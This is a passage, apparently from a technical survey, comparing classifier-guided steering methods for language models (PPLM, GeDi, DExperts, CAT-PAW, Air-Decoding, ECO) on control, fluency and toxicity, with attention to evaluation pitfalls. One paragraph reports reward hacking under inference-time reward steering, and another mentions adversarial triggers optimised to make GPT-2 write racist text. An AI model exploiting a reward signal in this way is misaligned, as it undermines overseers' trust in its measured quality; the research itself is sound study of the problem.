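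The difference is acceptable for developers who choose ω by reading token-weighted output, but the value they choose has a narrower meaning. It no longer represents the size of a panel that approves the finished text, or sets the penalty for departing from the base model. It also will not carry over to a sampler that weights whole texts. For an attribute such as rhyme, changing ω from 1 to 3 visibly narrows the output of token weighting but has no effect on rejection sampling.

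## What experiments show about control and fluency

A developer who chooses a weight by reading the output wants to know how much each increase will reduce fluency. Published experiments mostly use automatic measures: perplexity for fluency, label fidelity scored by a classifier for control, and Dist-n for variety. The results often conflict, partly because each measure gives better scores to certain kinds of text regardless of quality.

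### What perplexity measures

Suppose the base model p scores texts drawn from a steered distribution q. Their average negative log-probability is

−E_q[log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of q, is high when q spreads its probability over many texts. Perplexity, the exponential of this average per token, therefore rises as steering moves the text away from the base model and falls as the text loses variety. Neither change has to affect fluency. In the film example, all four reviews are equally grammatical, but perplexity rises from 3.2 without steering to 4.2 at ω = 3 and 9.3 at ω = 10, because stronger steering favors *superb*, which is rarer than *fine*. Sampling from the Bayes' rule distribution at temperature 1/3 gives a perplexity of 2.1, because nearly every review then uses *fine*.

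Repetitive text benefits most when fluency is measured by perplexity. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) generated text with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and measured its perplexity with a much larger Llama model. Text from beam search had a perplexity of 8.0, compared with 12.2 for ordinary sampling, and they attributed the lower figure to repetition.

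Readers may also not notice lower perplexity. In *BEAMR*, Landsman, Chen and Zaidi (2022) used beam search to propose short continuations, then sampled one according to its probability and a sentiment classifier's score. When they steered towards positive text, BEAMR's perplexity was 19.6, compared with 29.0 for unsteered GPT-2, 47.6 for DExperts and 55.2 for GeDi, but human raters found it about as fluent as the other three. For negative text, the raters found BEAMR more fluent than DExperts and GeDi. Each comparison used only 20 prompts, so the raters could have missed a modest difference.

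Mean perplexity also doesn't distinguish a method that damages every text slightly from one that ruins a few. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 11,000, the mean is about 140. Liu and colleagues, who built DExperts, got a mean of 142 for PPLM when steering towards positive text, which they attributed to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity.

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, used a different measure, SLOR:

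SLOR(x) = [log p(x) − log p_u(x)] / n

Here n is the number of tokens and p_u(x) is the product of each token's probability without any context, so a text is no longer penalized for using rare words. The correction matters for chat models. Texts from Falcon 40B Instruct had a mean perplexity of 1,911, compared with 30 for PPLM, but their SLOR scores were almost equal (12.7 and 12.9, respectively).

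SLOR still gives higher scores to text that is predictable from its context, including repetitive text. On topic control, CTRL had the best SLOR score by a clear margin, but only 4 percent of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 62 percent for GeDi. Lorandi and Belz interpret this as fluent text with little variety, though the repetition itself may have produced the high score.

### Judges, word counts and raters

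A classifier used to evaluate the output can make the same mistakes as the one that steered it. Ahmed and colleagues used one toxicity classifier for both steering and evaluation, and treated its scores as ground truth. By that measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic text among ten generated fell from 37.25 to 0.25 percent. A separate classifier might well detect more toxicity, just as separate judges accepted fewer of PPLM's replies in Madotto and colleagues' test.

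Sharing training data is a milder version of this problem. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts' sentiment models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, and the classifier they used as a judge was trained on the same collection. GeDi's guide was trained on IMDb reviews, but this mismatch does not explain why DExperts scored higher, because GeDi's control fell by one or two points when Liu and colleagues retrained the guide on the Treebank.

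The choice of evaluation classifier can also change the ranking. Lorandi and Belz used three sentiment classifiers. Two, trained on the Treebank, found the intended sentiment in 95 and 98 percent of GeDi's texts, while the third, trained on Yelp reviews, found it in 81 percent. The third apparently missed 27 percent of the positive reviews in a standard Yelp set, so it probably undercounts successful positive steering. Averaged across the three classifiers, GeDi scores 91.2 percent, behind Prior CTG (92.6 percent), which steers GPT-2 with learned input vectors. By majority vote, GeDi leads 97.4 percent to 92.4.

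Dist-n depends on how much text goes into it, because longer texts have to reuse words such as "the". In Lorandi and Belz's study, the maximum length was 20 tokens for DExperts, 50 for PPLM, 100 for GeDi and 256 for CTRL. DExperts, which had the shortest limit of these, had the highest Dist-1 for sentiment. The number of texts also matters when the measure pools them. BOLT, which tunes biases added to the logits, had a Dist-1 of 7.9 percent on the sentiment task and 40.5 percent on the keyword task, where it scored nearly four times as high as the next best system. Much of that lead probably comes from the small number of prompts, because BOLT was so slow at keywords that Lorandi and Belz ran it on only 35, while the other systems had more than 7,000.

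Human raters avoid these errors, but in these studies they read either short texts or few of them. Liu and colleagues showed them continuations of at most 20 tokens. Raters can spot a broken sentence in a text that short, but they can't tell whether it would start repeating itself after a paragraph. Krause and colleagues used longer passages, but only 50 per system for sentiment. With so few passages, a difference of 0.19 on their five-point fluency scale was not statistically significant.

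### Running twelve systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz set out to measure how far differences in evaluation distort published results. In September 2023 they searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found 110 that introduced a new control method or model. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten of those came with both code and trained models. They dropped two of the ten for incompatible topics and added two chat models and two widely used older systems, making twelve in total. They ran the systems on up to four sets of prompts with three random seeds and evaluated all the output the same way.

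For six systems, they could compare the new label fidelity with the original papers on the same prompts.

| System and task | Original paper | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
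| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight results were lower in the re-run. The correlation between the two columns was only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published figures may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

The largest discrepancy is almost certainly an error in the re-run. The re-run's appendix lists a weight of α = 0.0 for DExperts, which switches the steering off, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2 and −3.2. The result fits that explanation, since unsteered GPT-2 produces positive text 50.0 percent of the time on these neutral prompts. Without the DExperts pair, the correlation rises to about 0.74. This is rough because only seven pairs remain, but it suggests that the original results are a better guide than the study's main finding implies.

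The appendix is not fully reliable either. It lists ten updates per token for PPLM's topic runs and three for sentiment, the reverse of Dathathri and colleagues' settings. The sentiment runs took longer, at 37 seconds per text compared with 12 for topic, which suggests that the runs used the original settings and were mislabeled in the appendix.

The study still gives good reason to use several judges and standard prompts. CAT-PAW's topic score, for example, rose by 27 points under the new conditions. However, comparing systems at their published settings is not fair if those settings steer with different strengths.

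### DExperts' test on 10,000 prompts

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. They took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and had each system write 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long. The base model was GPT-2 Large, and all systems used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

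Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the texts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher, and the perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL.

| System | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
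| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.80 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The first column counts prompts, so its figures are much higher than the toxicity rate for single texts. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, GPT-2's figure of 0.520 would mean that about 3 percent of its texts were toxic.

DExperts removed the most toxicity and PPLM removed almost none, though both raised perplexity by about a quarter. In a separate test on 120 prompts, human raters judged DExperts' output less toxic than each competing system's more often than they judged it more toxic. They also rated it about as fluent as the output of unsteered GPT-2.

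On sentiment, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that pull the other way. GPT-2 continued the "negative" prompts with negative text all 25 times, while the "neutral" ones led to positive text about half the time. These are the results of steering towards positive text:

| System | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
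| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert writing by itself | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

With the same weight on the classifier, almost all neutral prompts led to positive text, but only about a third of negative prompts did. The control a given weight provides therefore depends heavily on what the base model would have written without the classifier.

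Liu and colleagues then varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Perplexity rose smoothly as the text became more positive or more negative. They chose 3.2 and −3.2 because beyond about those values, the same loss of fluency produced a smaller change in sentiment. Exact weighting has similar diminishing returns. Perplexity was almost identical at the two settings (45.8 and 45.9), and the share of positive text was 94.5 percent at 3.2 and 3.8 percent at −3.2. Varying α between 1.0 and 2.2 for toxicity gave a similar curve.

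### Why the two papers disagree about GeDi

In Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, GeDi more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. But Krause and colleagues' own raters found almost no loss of fluency when GeDi steered text away from toxicity. Fluency scores, out of 5, fell from 4.10 to 4.07 with nucleus sampling and rose from 4.32 to 4.47 with greedy decoding. For GPT-3, the score fell from 4.32 to 4.23, a difference that could be due to chance.

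The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Krause and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 | GPT-2 Large |
| Decoding | Greedy or nucleus | Nucleus |
| GeDi's repetition penalty when sampling | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Length | Long passages | At most 20 tokens |
| Main evidence on fluency | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Perplexity |
| Tuning | GeDi and PPLM | DExperts, and PPLM for toxicity |

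Measuring fluency by perplexity explains some of the disagreement, because perplexity rises whenever steering makes the wording less typical of GPT-2. It can't explain all of it, because human raters also found GeDi less fluent when it steered towards negative sentiment. Liu and colleagues' raters found it much less fluent than DExperts at steering positive prompts towards negative text, and Krause and colleagues' own raters also found its negative text less fluent. The studies therefore conflict mainly on toxicity, and to a lesser extent on positive text.

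Text length probably affects the results a good deal, because GeDi's weight has less effect as the text grows. Liu and colleagues measured only the opening, where GeDi steers most strongly. In a long passage, a rater's overall impression may depend mostly on the many lightly steered sentences that follow.

GeDi's settings may have raised its perplexity further. It used a repetition penalty, which raises perplexity by lowering the probability of words already used, while the unsteered GPT-2 in Liu and colleagues' test apparently had none. Their appendix also lists a filter threshold of 0.8 for GeDi and no bias towards the non-toxic class, rather than the gentler settings that Krause and colleagues chose for toxicity in 2020. If the toxicity test used the listed settings, GeDi steered the text much more strongly than its developers intended.

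The difference in base model seems less important, since GPT-2 Large and XL are closely related. Decoding could matter more. A sampler can pick an unlikely token that GeDi has made only somewhat more probable, whereas greedy decoding picks one only if steering has moved it to the top. DExperts avoids the least likely tokens by truncating the base model's distribution before steering.

In Krause and colleagues' ratings, fluency rose from 4.32 to 4.47 with steering away from toxicity. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but there is no obvious reason why such steering would improve grammar. Raters may have given offensive texts lower marks for fluency, which would hide some of the loss of fluency caused by steering. Neither paper varied one factor at a time, so the relative size of these effects is unknown. Rating both systems on the same long passages, with matched penalties,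 would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Curves over the weight

Most comparisons report only one setting per method, but two settings of the same method can differ in control and fluency as much as two different methods do. On negative prompts, the positive expert alone produced more positive text than DExperts, but with higher perplexity. A larger α would probably have raised both positivity and perplexity for DExperts, so these results don't show which approach is better.

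Testing each method at a single setting can settle part of a comparison if one method does worse on both control and fluency. In the toxicity test, GeDi had more toxic output than DExperts and a higher perplexity. If increasing GeDi's weight always lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, matching DExperts' toxicity of 0.128 would have raised GeDi's perplexity above 60, so DExperts was better at that level of control. The result doesn't show which method is more fluent under weaker control, such as at a toxicity of 0.36, where GeDi would have needed a smaller weight.

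To compare methods fairly, researchers can vary each method's weight from zero upwards and plot control against fluency. They have to use the same base model, prompts, length and truncation for all methods, so that every curve starts from the same unsteered text. They can then compare fluency at equal control. A method whose curve lies above the other's throughout is better on these measures. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much control the user needs.

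Some methods have more than one setting that affects steering strength. GeDi has a filter as well as a weight, and Landsman and colleagues found that longer beams lowered perplexity while a larger scale on the classifier's score gave more of the intended sentiment. A fair curve for such a method uses the settings that give the best fluency at each level of control, chosen on prompts outside the test. Otherwise the most thoroughly tuned method has an advantage. Liu and colleagues tuned PPLM's step size for toxicity on 20 prompts, but lacked the resources to repeat the search for sentiment, where PPLM's perplexity was worst. When Krause and colleagues removed parts of GeDi, they retuned what was left to a similar perplexity, so the variants can be compared fairly at one point on the curve.

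A curve of control against fluency is only as reliable as the measures it plots. If stronger steering makes a text repeat itself, perplexity may fall, and the curve will show no loss of fluency even though the text is worse. Averages also don't distinguish slight damage to every text from severe damage to a few. Even with an accurate curve, users still have to decide how much fluency to give up for a more positive review.

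### Comparison with asking in the prompt

A user of an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow requests, can ask for a positive continuation. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared such prompting with several steering methods on models of about seven billion parameters. Three raters scored each text from 1 to 10 for control and fluency. Each task had 50 prompts, except the topic task, which had 20. The table gives both scores, control first, for Mistral Instruct. One of the researchers wrote the human texts.

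| Task | Human | Plain instruction | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 7.92 / 7.54 | 7.86 / 7.66 | 7.35 / 7.61 |
| Positive sentiment | 8.04 / 7.48 | 8.11 / 7.44 | 7.49 / 7.10 |
| World news | 7.84 / 7.68 | 7.89 / 7.72 | 7.14 / 7.27 |
| Sensational style | 7.24 / 7.37 | 7.20 / 7.52 | 7.18 / 7.35 |
| Exciting story | 7.44 / 7.46 | 7.53 / 7.58 | 6.97 / 7.54 |

The instruction did better than FUDGE on four tasks and about equally well on sensational style. It needed no classifier, and Ashok and Póczos did not refine its wording. It also scored higher than DExperts on the three tasks where they tested DExperts with Mistral Instruct. DExperts' fluency score for world news was only 6.40.

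The differences are mostly about half a point, and each steering method appears at a single setting, so a poor choice of weight could partly explain the result. Prompting also had clear limits. The prompted model succeeded 12 percent of the time when asked to write exactly five words and 92 percent of the time when asked for exactly two sentences. NeuroLogic, which scores a projected continuation for each candidate token, succeeded 100 percent of the time on the two-sentence task.

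Lorandi and Belz reached the opposite conclusion with larger chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. They write that specialised techniques consistently outperformed general-purpose models. For sentiment, though, Llama 2 scored 90.7 percent with a plain instruction, nearly the same as GeDi's 91.2. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2's score to 82.1.

The gap was much larger for topics, where Llama 2 scored 55.6 percent and GeDi 84.0. But all three topic judges were trained on AG News, the same collection of news articles used to train GeDi's guide. The prompt asked for text "with" a topic such as "World", without explaining that this means foreign news. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects familiarity with AG News categories. The specialised systems did need far less memory, with GeDi and its base model taking about 9 gigabytes and Llama 2 taking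 138.

Few studies published in 2025 or 2026 compare classifier steering with prompting on current models. Lorandi and Belz's recent study uses chat models from 2023. In their main experiments, Ahmed and colleagues compare their method with sampling, beam search and picking the best of several drafts, but not with a prompted model, GeDi or DExperts. *From Instruction to Output* (2026) argues that prompting handles tone and framing more flexibly than changing token probabilities does, but it relies on earlier literature for this claim.

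Models of late 2026 follow instructions much better than Llama 2 did, which leaves less for a classifier to improve and probably strengthens the case for prompting. For a yes-or-no attribute, exact conditioning can raise the success rate by at most the share of texts that fail without steering. If a prompt already succeeds 95 percent of the time, a perfect classifier can add only five percentage points, compared with 50 for a base model that succeeds half the time. Steering can help more where instructions often fail, as they did with exact word counts.

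## Why strong weights damage text, and weights that vary by token

Strong steering still damages text from recent models. Zhou and colleagues measured the perplexity of text from the diffusion model LLaDA at several guidance weights. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at an offset weight of 0.5. It rose once the weight passed about 1, and at a weight of 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. In some tasks, light guidance produced lower perplexity than no guidance. For sentiment, it reduced perplexity from 84 to 31.

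Researchers have offered three explanations for the damage. Steering may force the attribute into positions where it doesn't belong, or it may lead to text so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier's scores become unreliable. The classifier may also favour attribute words so heavily that a large weight makes the model choose them even where they are ungrammatical. These explanations could all be true, and experiments rarely distinguish between them.

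### Steering at the wrong position

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, used PPLM to steer a text beginning "The potato" towards the military. At the highest of three strengths, PPLM followed the words "one of the world's first" with *war*, although GPT-2's most likely continuations were all about food and crops. The text therefore described the potato as one of the first "war weapons", and the next sentence became incoherent, with the phrase "war war for war".

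Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the weight at each position by a factor f_t, which they call the regulator:

ω_t = ω · f_t, with f_t = (1/τ) · Σ_{w in list} p(w | x_{1:t−1})

The sum is the base model's probability that the next token is on a list of words related to the attribute. Steering weakens when the sum is below the threshold τ and strengthens, up to a ceiling, when it is above. The sentiment list includes negative words as well as positive ones because steering is useful where the base model is about to write *awful*. Gu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how relevant the next token would be to the attribute. It usually did worse than the word list, which they attribute to noise in its automatically labelled training data.

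Suppose a review begins "The film is one". The base model gives *of* a probability of 0.999 and *superb* 0.001. The prefix classifier scores *of* at 0.5, since "one of the" can lead to "best" or "worst", and *superb* at 0.95. A fixed weight of 10 raises the probability of *superb* to 38 percent, although the word hardly fits there. With τ = 0.03, which Gu and colleagues used for FUDGE on sentiment, the regulator cuts the weight to 0.33 and *superb* stays at 0.1 percent. After "The film was" in the earlier example, *superb* alone has a probability of 0.1, well above τ, so the weight stays at its ceiling, which Gu and colleagues also set to 10 for FUDGE.

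| Probability of *superb* | Base model | Fixed weight of 10 | CAT-PAW | Whole texts weighted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "The film is one" (function word expected) | 0.1% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| After "The film was" (adjective expected) | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last column assumes that half the texts beginning "The film is one of" eventually score 0.95 and the other half 0.05. Weighting whole texts then favours *superb* over *of* by a factor of two, because many texts that continue with *of* become just as positive later. Token weighting favours it by a factor of about 600, because it raises the average score of 0.5 to the tenth power. So at least some of the damage at function words comes from applying the weight token by token, and a high weight on whole texts would avoid it.

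Gu and colleagues tested CAT-PAW with GPT-2 Medium on two openings that are very hard to continue positively, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They varied the weight for each method and fitted a line to perplexity against positivity. The table shows how much perplexity rose for every ten points of positivity and how human raters scored the best setting.

| Method | Perplexity rise, fixed weight | Perplexity rise, CAT-PAW | Rated positivity (−1 to 1) | Rated fluency (1 to 5) |
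|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 2.73 → 3.03 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 2.88 → 2.92 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 3.46 → 3.48 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.09 → 0.23 | 3.20 → 3.25 |

The increase in perplexity from steering shrank by more than half for every method, but readers noticed little difference in fluency except with PPLM. The improvement was smaller on PPLM's original 15 openings, which are easier to continue with positive text.

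Gu and colleagues measured topic control by counting listed words, which can be misleading. At the point where PPLM wrote *war*, CAT-PAW wrote "major crops", which counts as military because *major* is on the military list. They acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as *tank* and *company*, sometimes cause errors in the regulator. They also write that it cannot assess a text as a whole, so it doesn't suit attributes such as clickbait that no word list captures.

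### A classifier on unfamiliar text

Dathathri and colleagues warned in the PPLM paper that unchecked steering soon produces "adversarial or fooling examples" as the text becomes one to which the base model assigns low probability. Ordinary reviews contain almost nothing like "great great great", so a classifier trained on them is extrapolating when it gives that text a high score.

The classifier can also be wrong about fluent text. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives the example of a toxicity classifier trained on an internet forum where toxic posts tend to contain grammatical errors. The classifier may learn to treat good grammar as a sign of civility, and then miss toxic text from a base model that always writes grammatically. A larger weight magnifies such mistakes along with the classifier's correct judgements.

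If steering exploits a classifier's errors, the classifier's score should keep rising while independent judges see no improvement or a decline. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found this pattern with Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model than GPT-2, using ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to each candidate token's score. As the weight on the reward increased, the reward rose, but the replies won or tied less often when GPT-4 compared them with the alternative. The paper calls this reward hacking and distinguishes it from over-steering, in which the text degenerates so badly that even the reward falls.

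Capping the reward reduced reward hacking, and with the tightest cap none appeared even at high strength. The cap stops an extremely high score from overriding the base model's probabilities. It also lowered the reward, so a comparison based on the steering model's score alone would have favoured the worse replies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward harder must eventually lower true quality, and proposes a procedure for finding the best strength.

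Another remedy is to train the classifier on the base model's own output, as Yang and Klein did for verse and topics. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* does the same and attributes the lower quality of earlier methods to the mismatch in training data. This helps with text the base model normally writes, but a high weight can still push the output toward text the model would not normally write.

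### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "attribute collapse" for a rapid loss of fluency once the weight passes a critical value. It traces the problem to the class-conditional language models used to build a classifier, as in GeDi. In its example, the text so far is "The painting". The positive model gives *good* a probability of 0.1 and *of* a probability of 0.03, while the negative model gives *good* 0.01 and *of* 0.05. Bayes' rule then gives *good* a classifier probability of 0.91 and *of* 0.375, so a large weight favours *good* even though it doesn't fit the sentence.

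Air-Decoding replaces every probability P from the two conditional models with

P̃ = −1 / ln P

before applying Bayes' rule. The classifier's probability becomes 0.67 for *good* and 0.46 for *of*. The rest of the procedure, including the two running products, resembles GeDi's without the length normalisation. Both conditional models are the same frozen GPT-2 with different learned input vectors, trained on 5,000 reviews each.

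Zhong and colleagues write that they have not established why the reconstruction works. The formula suggests a reason. If a token has probability P under the wanted class and likelihood ratio r, its new ratio is

r̃ = 1 + ln r / |ln P|

A ratio of 10 becomes 2 if P is 0.1, but only 1.17 if P is one in a million. The transformation discounts evidence from rare tokens, whose ratios can be large by accident. DExperts addresses the same problem by truncating the base model's distribution, while GeDi's filter can make it worse. The reconstruction can also change which tokens the classifier prefers, whereas a smaller weight would weaken all evidence in the same proportion.

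Their illustration can't be typical, though, because they used a weight of 140 for sentiment with GPT-2 Medium. At that weight, even the reconstructed probabilities would favour *good* over *of* by a factor of about 10^22. It must be that either the two conditional models usually differ much less than in the example, or the running products soon make the classifier so confident that it nearly stops steering.

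Air-Decoding produced the intended sentiment in 96.8 percent of texts, with a perplexity of 26.7 and a human fluency rating of 3.96 out of 5. GeDi reached 94.2 percent, with a perplexity of 169.9 and a rating of 2.60. GeDi's poor fluency is unsurprising, because Zhong and colleagues ran it at a weight of 160, more than five times its published weight for sentiment. They also used 50-token texts with very short openings, where the weight has the most effect.

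Their test of Air-Decoding with and without the reconstruction is better evidence. Both versions controlled sentiment well at high weights, but perplexity kept rising only without the reconstruction, and that version produced visibly damaged text such as "wasted wasted wasted". Zhong and colleagues also counted how many of the 200 most probable tokens in the steered distribution were among the top 200 of both the base model and the classifier. The share settled at about 10 percent with the reconstruction and 1 percent without it, so the reconstruction left more tokens that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

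The benefit of the reconstruction depended on the task and the training data. Without it, fluency declined less for topics than for sentiment. In the toxicity test, text was less toxic without the reconstruction, so some of the gain in fluency came from weaker control. With fewer than 500 training texts per class, perplexity rose as the weight increased, even with the reconstruction.

Control also fades in longer texts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, split Air-Decoding's outputs in half and found the intended sentiment in 91.8 percent of the second halves of 256-token texts, but in only 74.9 percent for 512-token texts. They attribute the decline to the conditional models' attention. An instruction or a set of learned vectors at the start of the input specifies the attribute, and it receives a smaller share of attention as the text grows. Classifier saturation could also contribute,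 since Air-Decoding doesn't normalise for length.

### Setting the weight from entropy

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the weight according to how uncertain the base model and the classifier are, as measured by entropy. ECO takes the base model's k most probable tokens and computes two entropies at each step: H_p from the base model's probabilities for them, and H_a from the classifier's scores for them, after a softmax makes each set sum to 1. The next-token distribution is then proportional to

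p(x_t | x_{1:t−1})^{α_p} · p(a | x_{1:t})^{ω·α_a}, with α_p = 1 + 1/(1 + H_p) and α_a = 1 + 1/(1 + H_a)

When the base model is nearly certain of the next word, α_p approaches 2 and the base model's predictions get more weight. When many words are plausible, the classifier has relatively more influence. One sentence in the paper describes the reverse, with α_p rising as entropy rises, but in the formula and the rest of the explanation it falls.

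Shin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so the effective weight is ω · α_a/α_p. Both α values lie between 1 and 2, so ECO can at most halve or double the fixed weight. In the example above, it would reduce a weight of 10 to about 8 after "The film is one" and leave it at about 10 after "The film was". CAT-PAW reduces the weight much further, to 0.33.

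Entropy is also an imperfect sign of where an attribute belongs, because a position can have many plausible continuations without being a good place to express an emotion. Shin and colleagues measured average entropy by part of speech in the conversation model DialoGPT. Prepositions averaged 3.04 and adjectives 5.00, as one would hope, but auxiliary verbs such as *is* averaged 5.10 in the smaller version of the model.

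The main test used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations labelled by emotion. Shin and colleagues tuned the weight for each method until its replies matched the uncontrolled model's grammar score, then compared how often the replies had the intended emotion. This avoids much of the problem of comparing methods at arbitrary weights. With FUDGE, ECO raised the share of replies with the intended emotion from 77.0 to 81.0 percent. With Director, which builds the classifier into the language model as a second output layer, the share rose from 79.9 to 82.8 percent. Human raters also found Director's replies more sensible with ECO, scoring them 3.15 out of 5 compared with 2.75 without it. The entropy calculation added at most 1.5 percent to generation time.

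### How well the remedies hold up

On DailyDialog, ECO's improvement over Director shrank from 2.88 percentage points with a 176-million-parameter model to 0.39 with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.23 with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last figure is about three of the 1,286 test replies. Shin and colleagues say that ECO generalises across model sizes and domains. Their results on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about travel and bookings, give this some support, since ECO improved emotion control with Llama 2 by 2.72 points there. But on DailyDialog, prompting Llama 2 for the emotion worked 76.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than Director with ECO on the same model.

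Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, also found less benefit from variable weights in the largest model they used for this test. Their method compares a lightly steered step with an unsteered one, and adds less weight if the light steering has already made the attribute clearer or moved the text away from what the base model would write. On toxic prompts, this balanced toxicity and perplexity better than fixed weights for every size of GPT-2 except the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

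Larger gains came from a method that varies guidance over the steps of a diffusion model instead of by token. Zhou and Van de Cruys used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for each task with the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA. On shortening a sentence to a set range of lengths, success rose from 76.0 percent with the best fixed weight to 92.8 percent, and perplexity fell from 302 to 206. No single schedule suited every task. For sentiment, the learned guidance started strong and weakened, while for length and keywords it peaked partway through. The training reward combined the same kinds of measures as the evaluation, including perplexity, so some of the gain may reflect tuning to the measures rather than better text.

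Each remedy still has settings to tune. CAT-PAW needs a word list or a trained regulator, a threshold and usually a ceiling. Even for the same attribute, positive sentiment, the word-list threshold was 0.05 with PPLM and 0.0005 with GeDi. Gu and colleagues say they chose these values roughly, with fewer than three trials each on average, and expect better tuning to improve the results. ECO has two softmax temperatures as well as ω. Shin and colleagues found that temperatures from 0.1 to 5 made little difference, but a temperature of 10 improved control and worsened grammar. Air-Decoding's reconstruction adds no settings, but the method still needs a weight, and the best weight ranged from 60 to 140 across tasks.

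A variable weight also makes the target distribution harder to state, because no single ω describes it. Even with ω set to 1 and a correct classifier, CAT-PAW and ECO generally don't sample from p(x|a), because they change the exponents from step to step and the intermediate classifier terms no longer cancel.

Sequential Monte Carlo could restore a stated target distribution. The sampler would use the variable weight to propose the next tokens, then reweight the drafts to correct for the difference from the weighted distribution. The regulator would then affect how many drafts the sampler needs, but not its target distribution. None of the three papers tries this. The correction would also help separate the explanations for damaged text. If the text became fluent after the correction, that would point to token-by-token weighting as the cause. If it stayed bad even with many drafts, that would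 point to the classifier.

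## Reducing toxicity, and producing it with the same method

The PPLM, GeDi and DExperts papers all test whether steering can stop a language model from producing insults, threats and slurs. Most of these tests use the definition behind the Perspective API classifier, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The wanted attribute a is then "not toxic". This application has the most obvious social value, but it is also where a biased classifier or a malicious user can do the most harm.

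### Prompts built to provoke GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer toxicity classifier on labelled online comments and used PPLM to move the cache away from the toxic class. They first tried it on ten adversarial triggers, strings of mostly disconnected words that another group's program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts per trigger. PPLM reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 without steering (63.6 percent) to 23 of 500 (4.6 percent), and the rate fell for every trigger.

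They also used three ordinary prompts, each consisting only of a group's name.

| Group named in the prompt | Toxic without steering | Toxic with PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.23 |
| Jewish people | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| Black people | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and neither is the combined fall from 15 toxic texts to 10. But the samples are large enough to show that PPLM reduced toxicity less here than on the triggers, where it removed 93 percent of toxic texts. At that rate, only about one of the 15 would have remained.

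A trigger depends on GPT-2's exact response to a strange string, so almost any change to the cache might disable it, even one that doesn't point away from toxicity. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop in toxicity came from the classifier.

### Human ratings of GeDi

Krause and colleagues wanted prompts that seemed harmless but often led to toxic text. They took web sentence openings that Perspective API scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and a second classifier rated as non-toxic. GPT-2 XL then continued each opening 32 times, and they kept the 100 openings with the most toxic continuations on average. Three annotators judged each new text by majority vote.

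| System | Toxic, sampled | Toxic, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 30% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 16% | 27% |
| GeDi's guide writing by itself | – | 37% |
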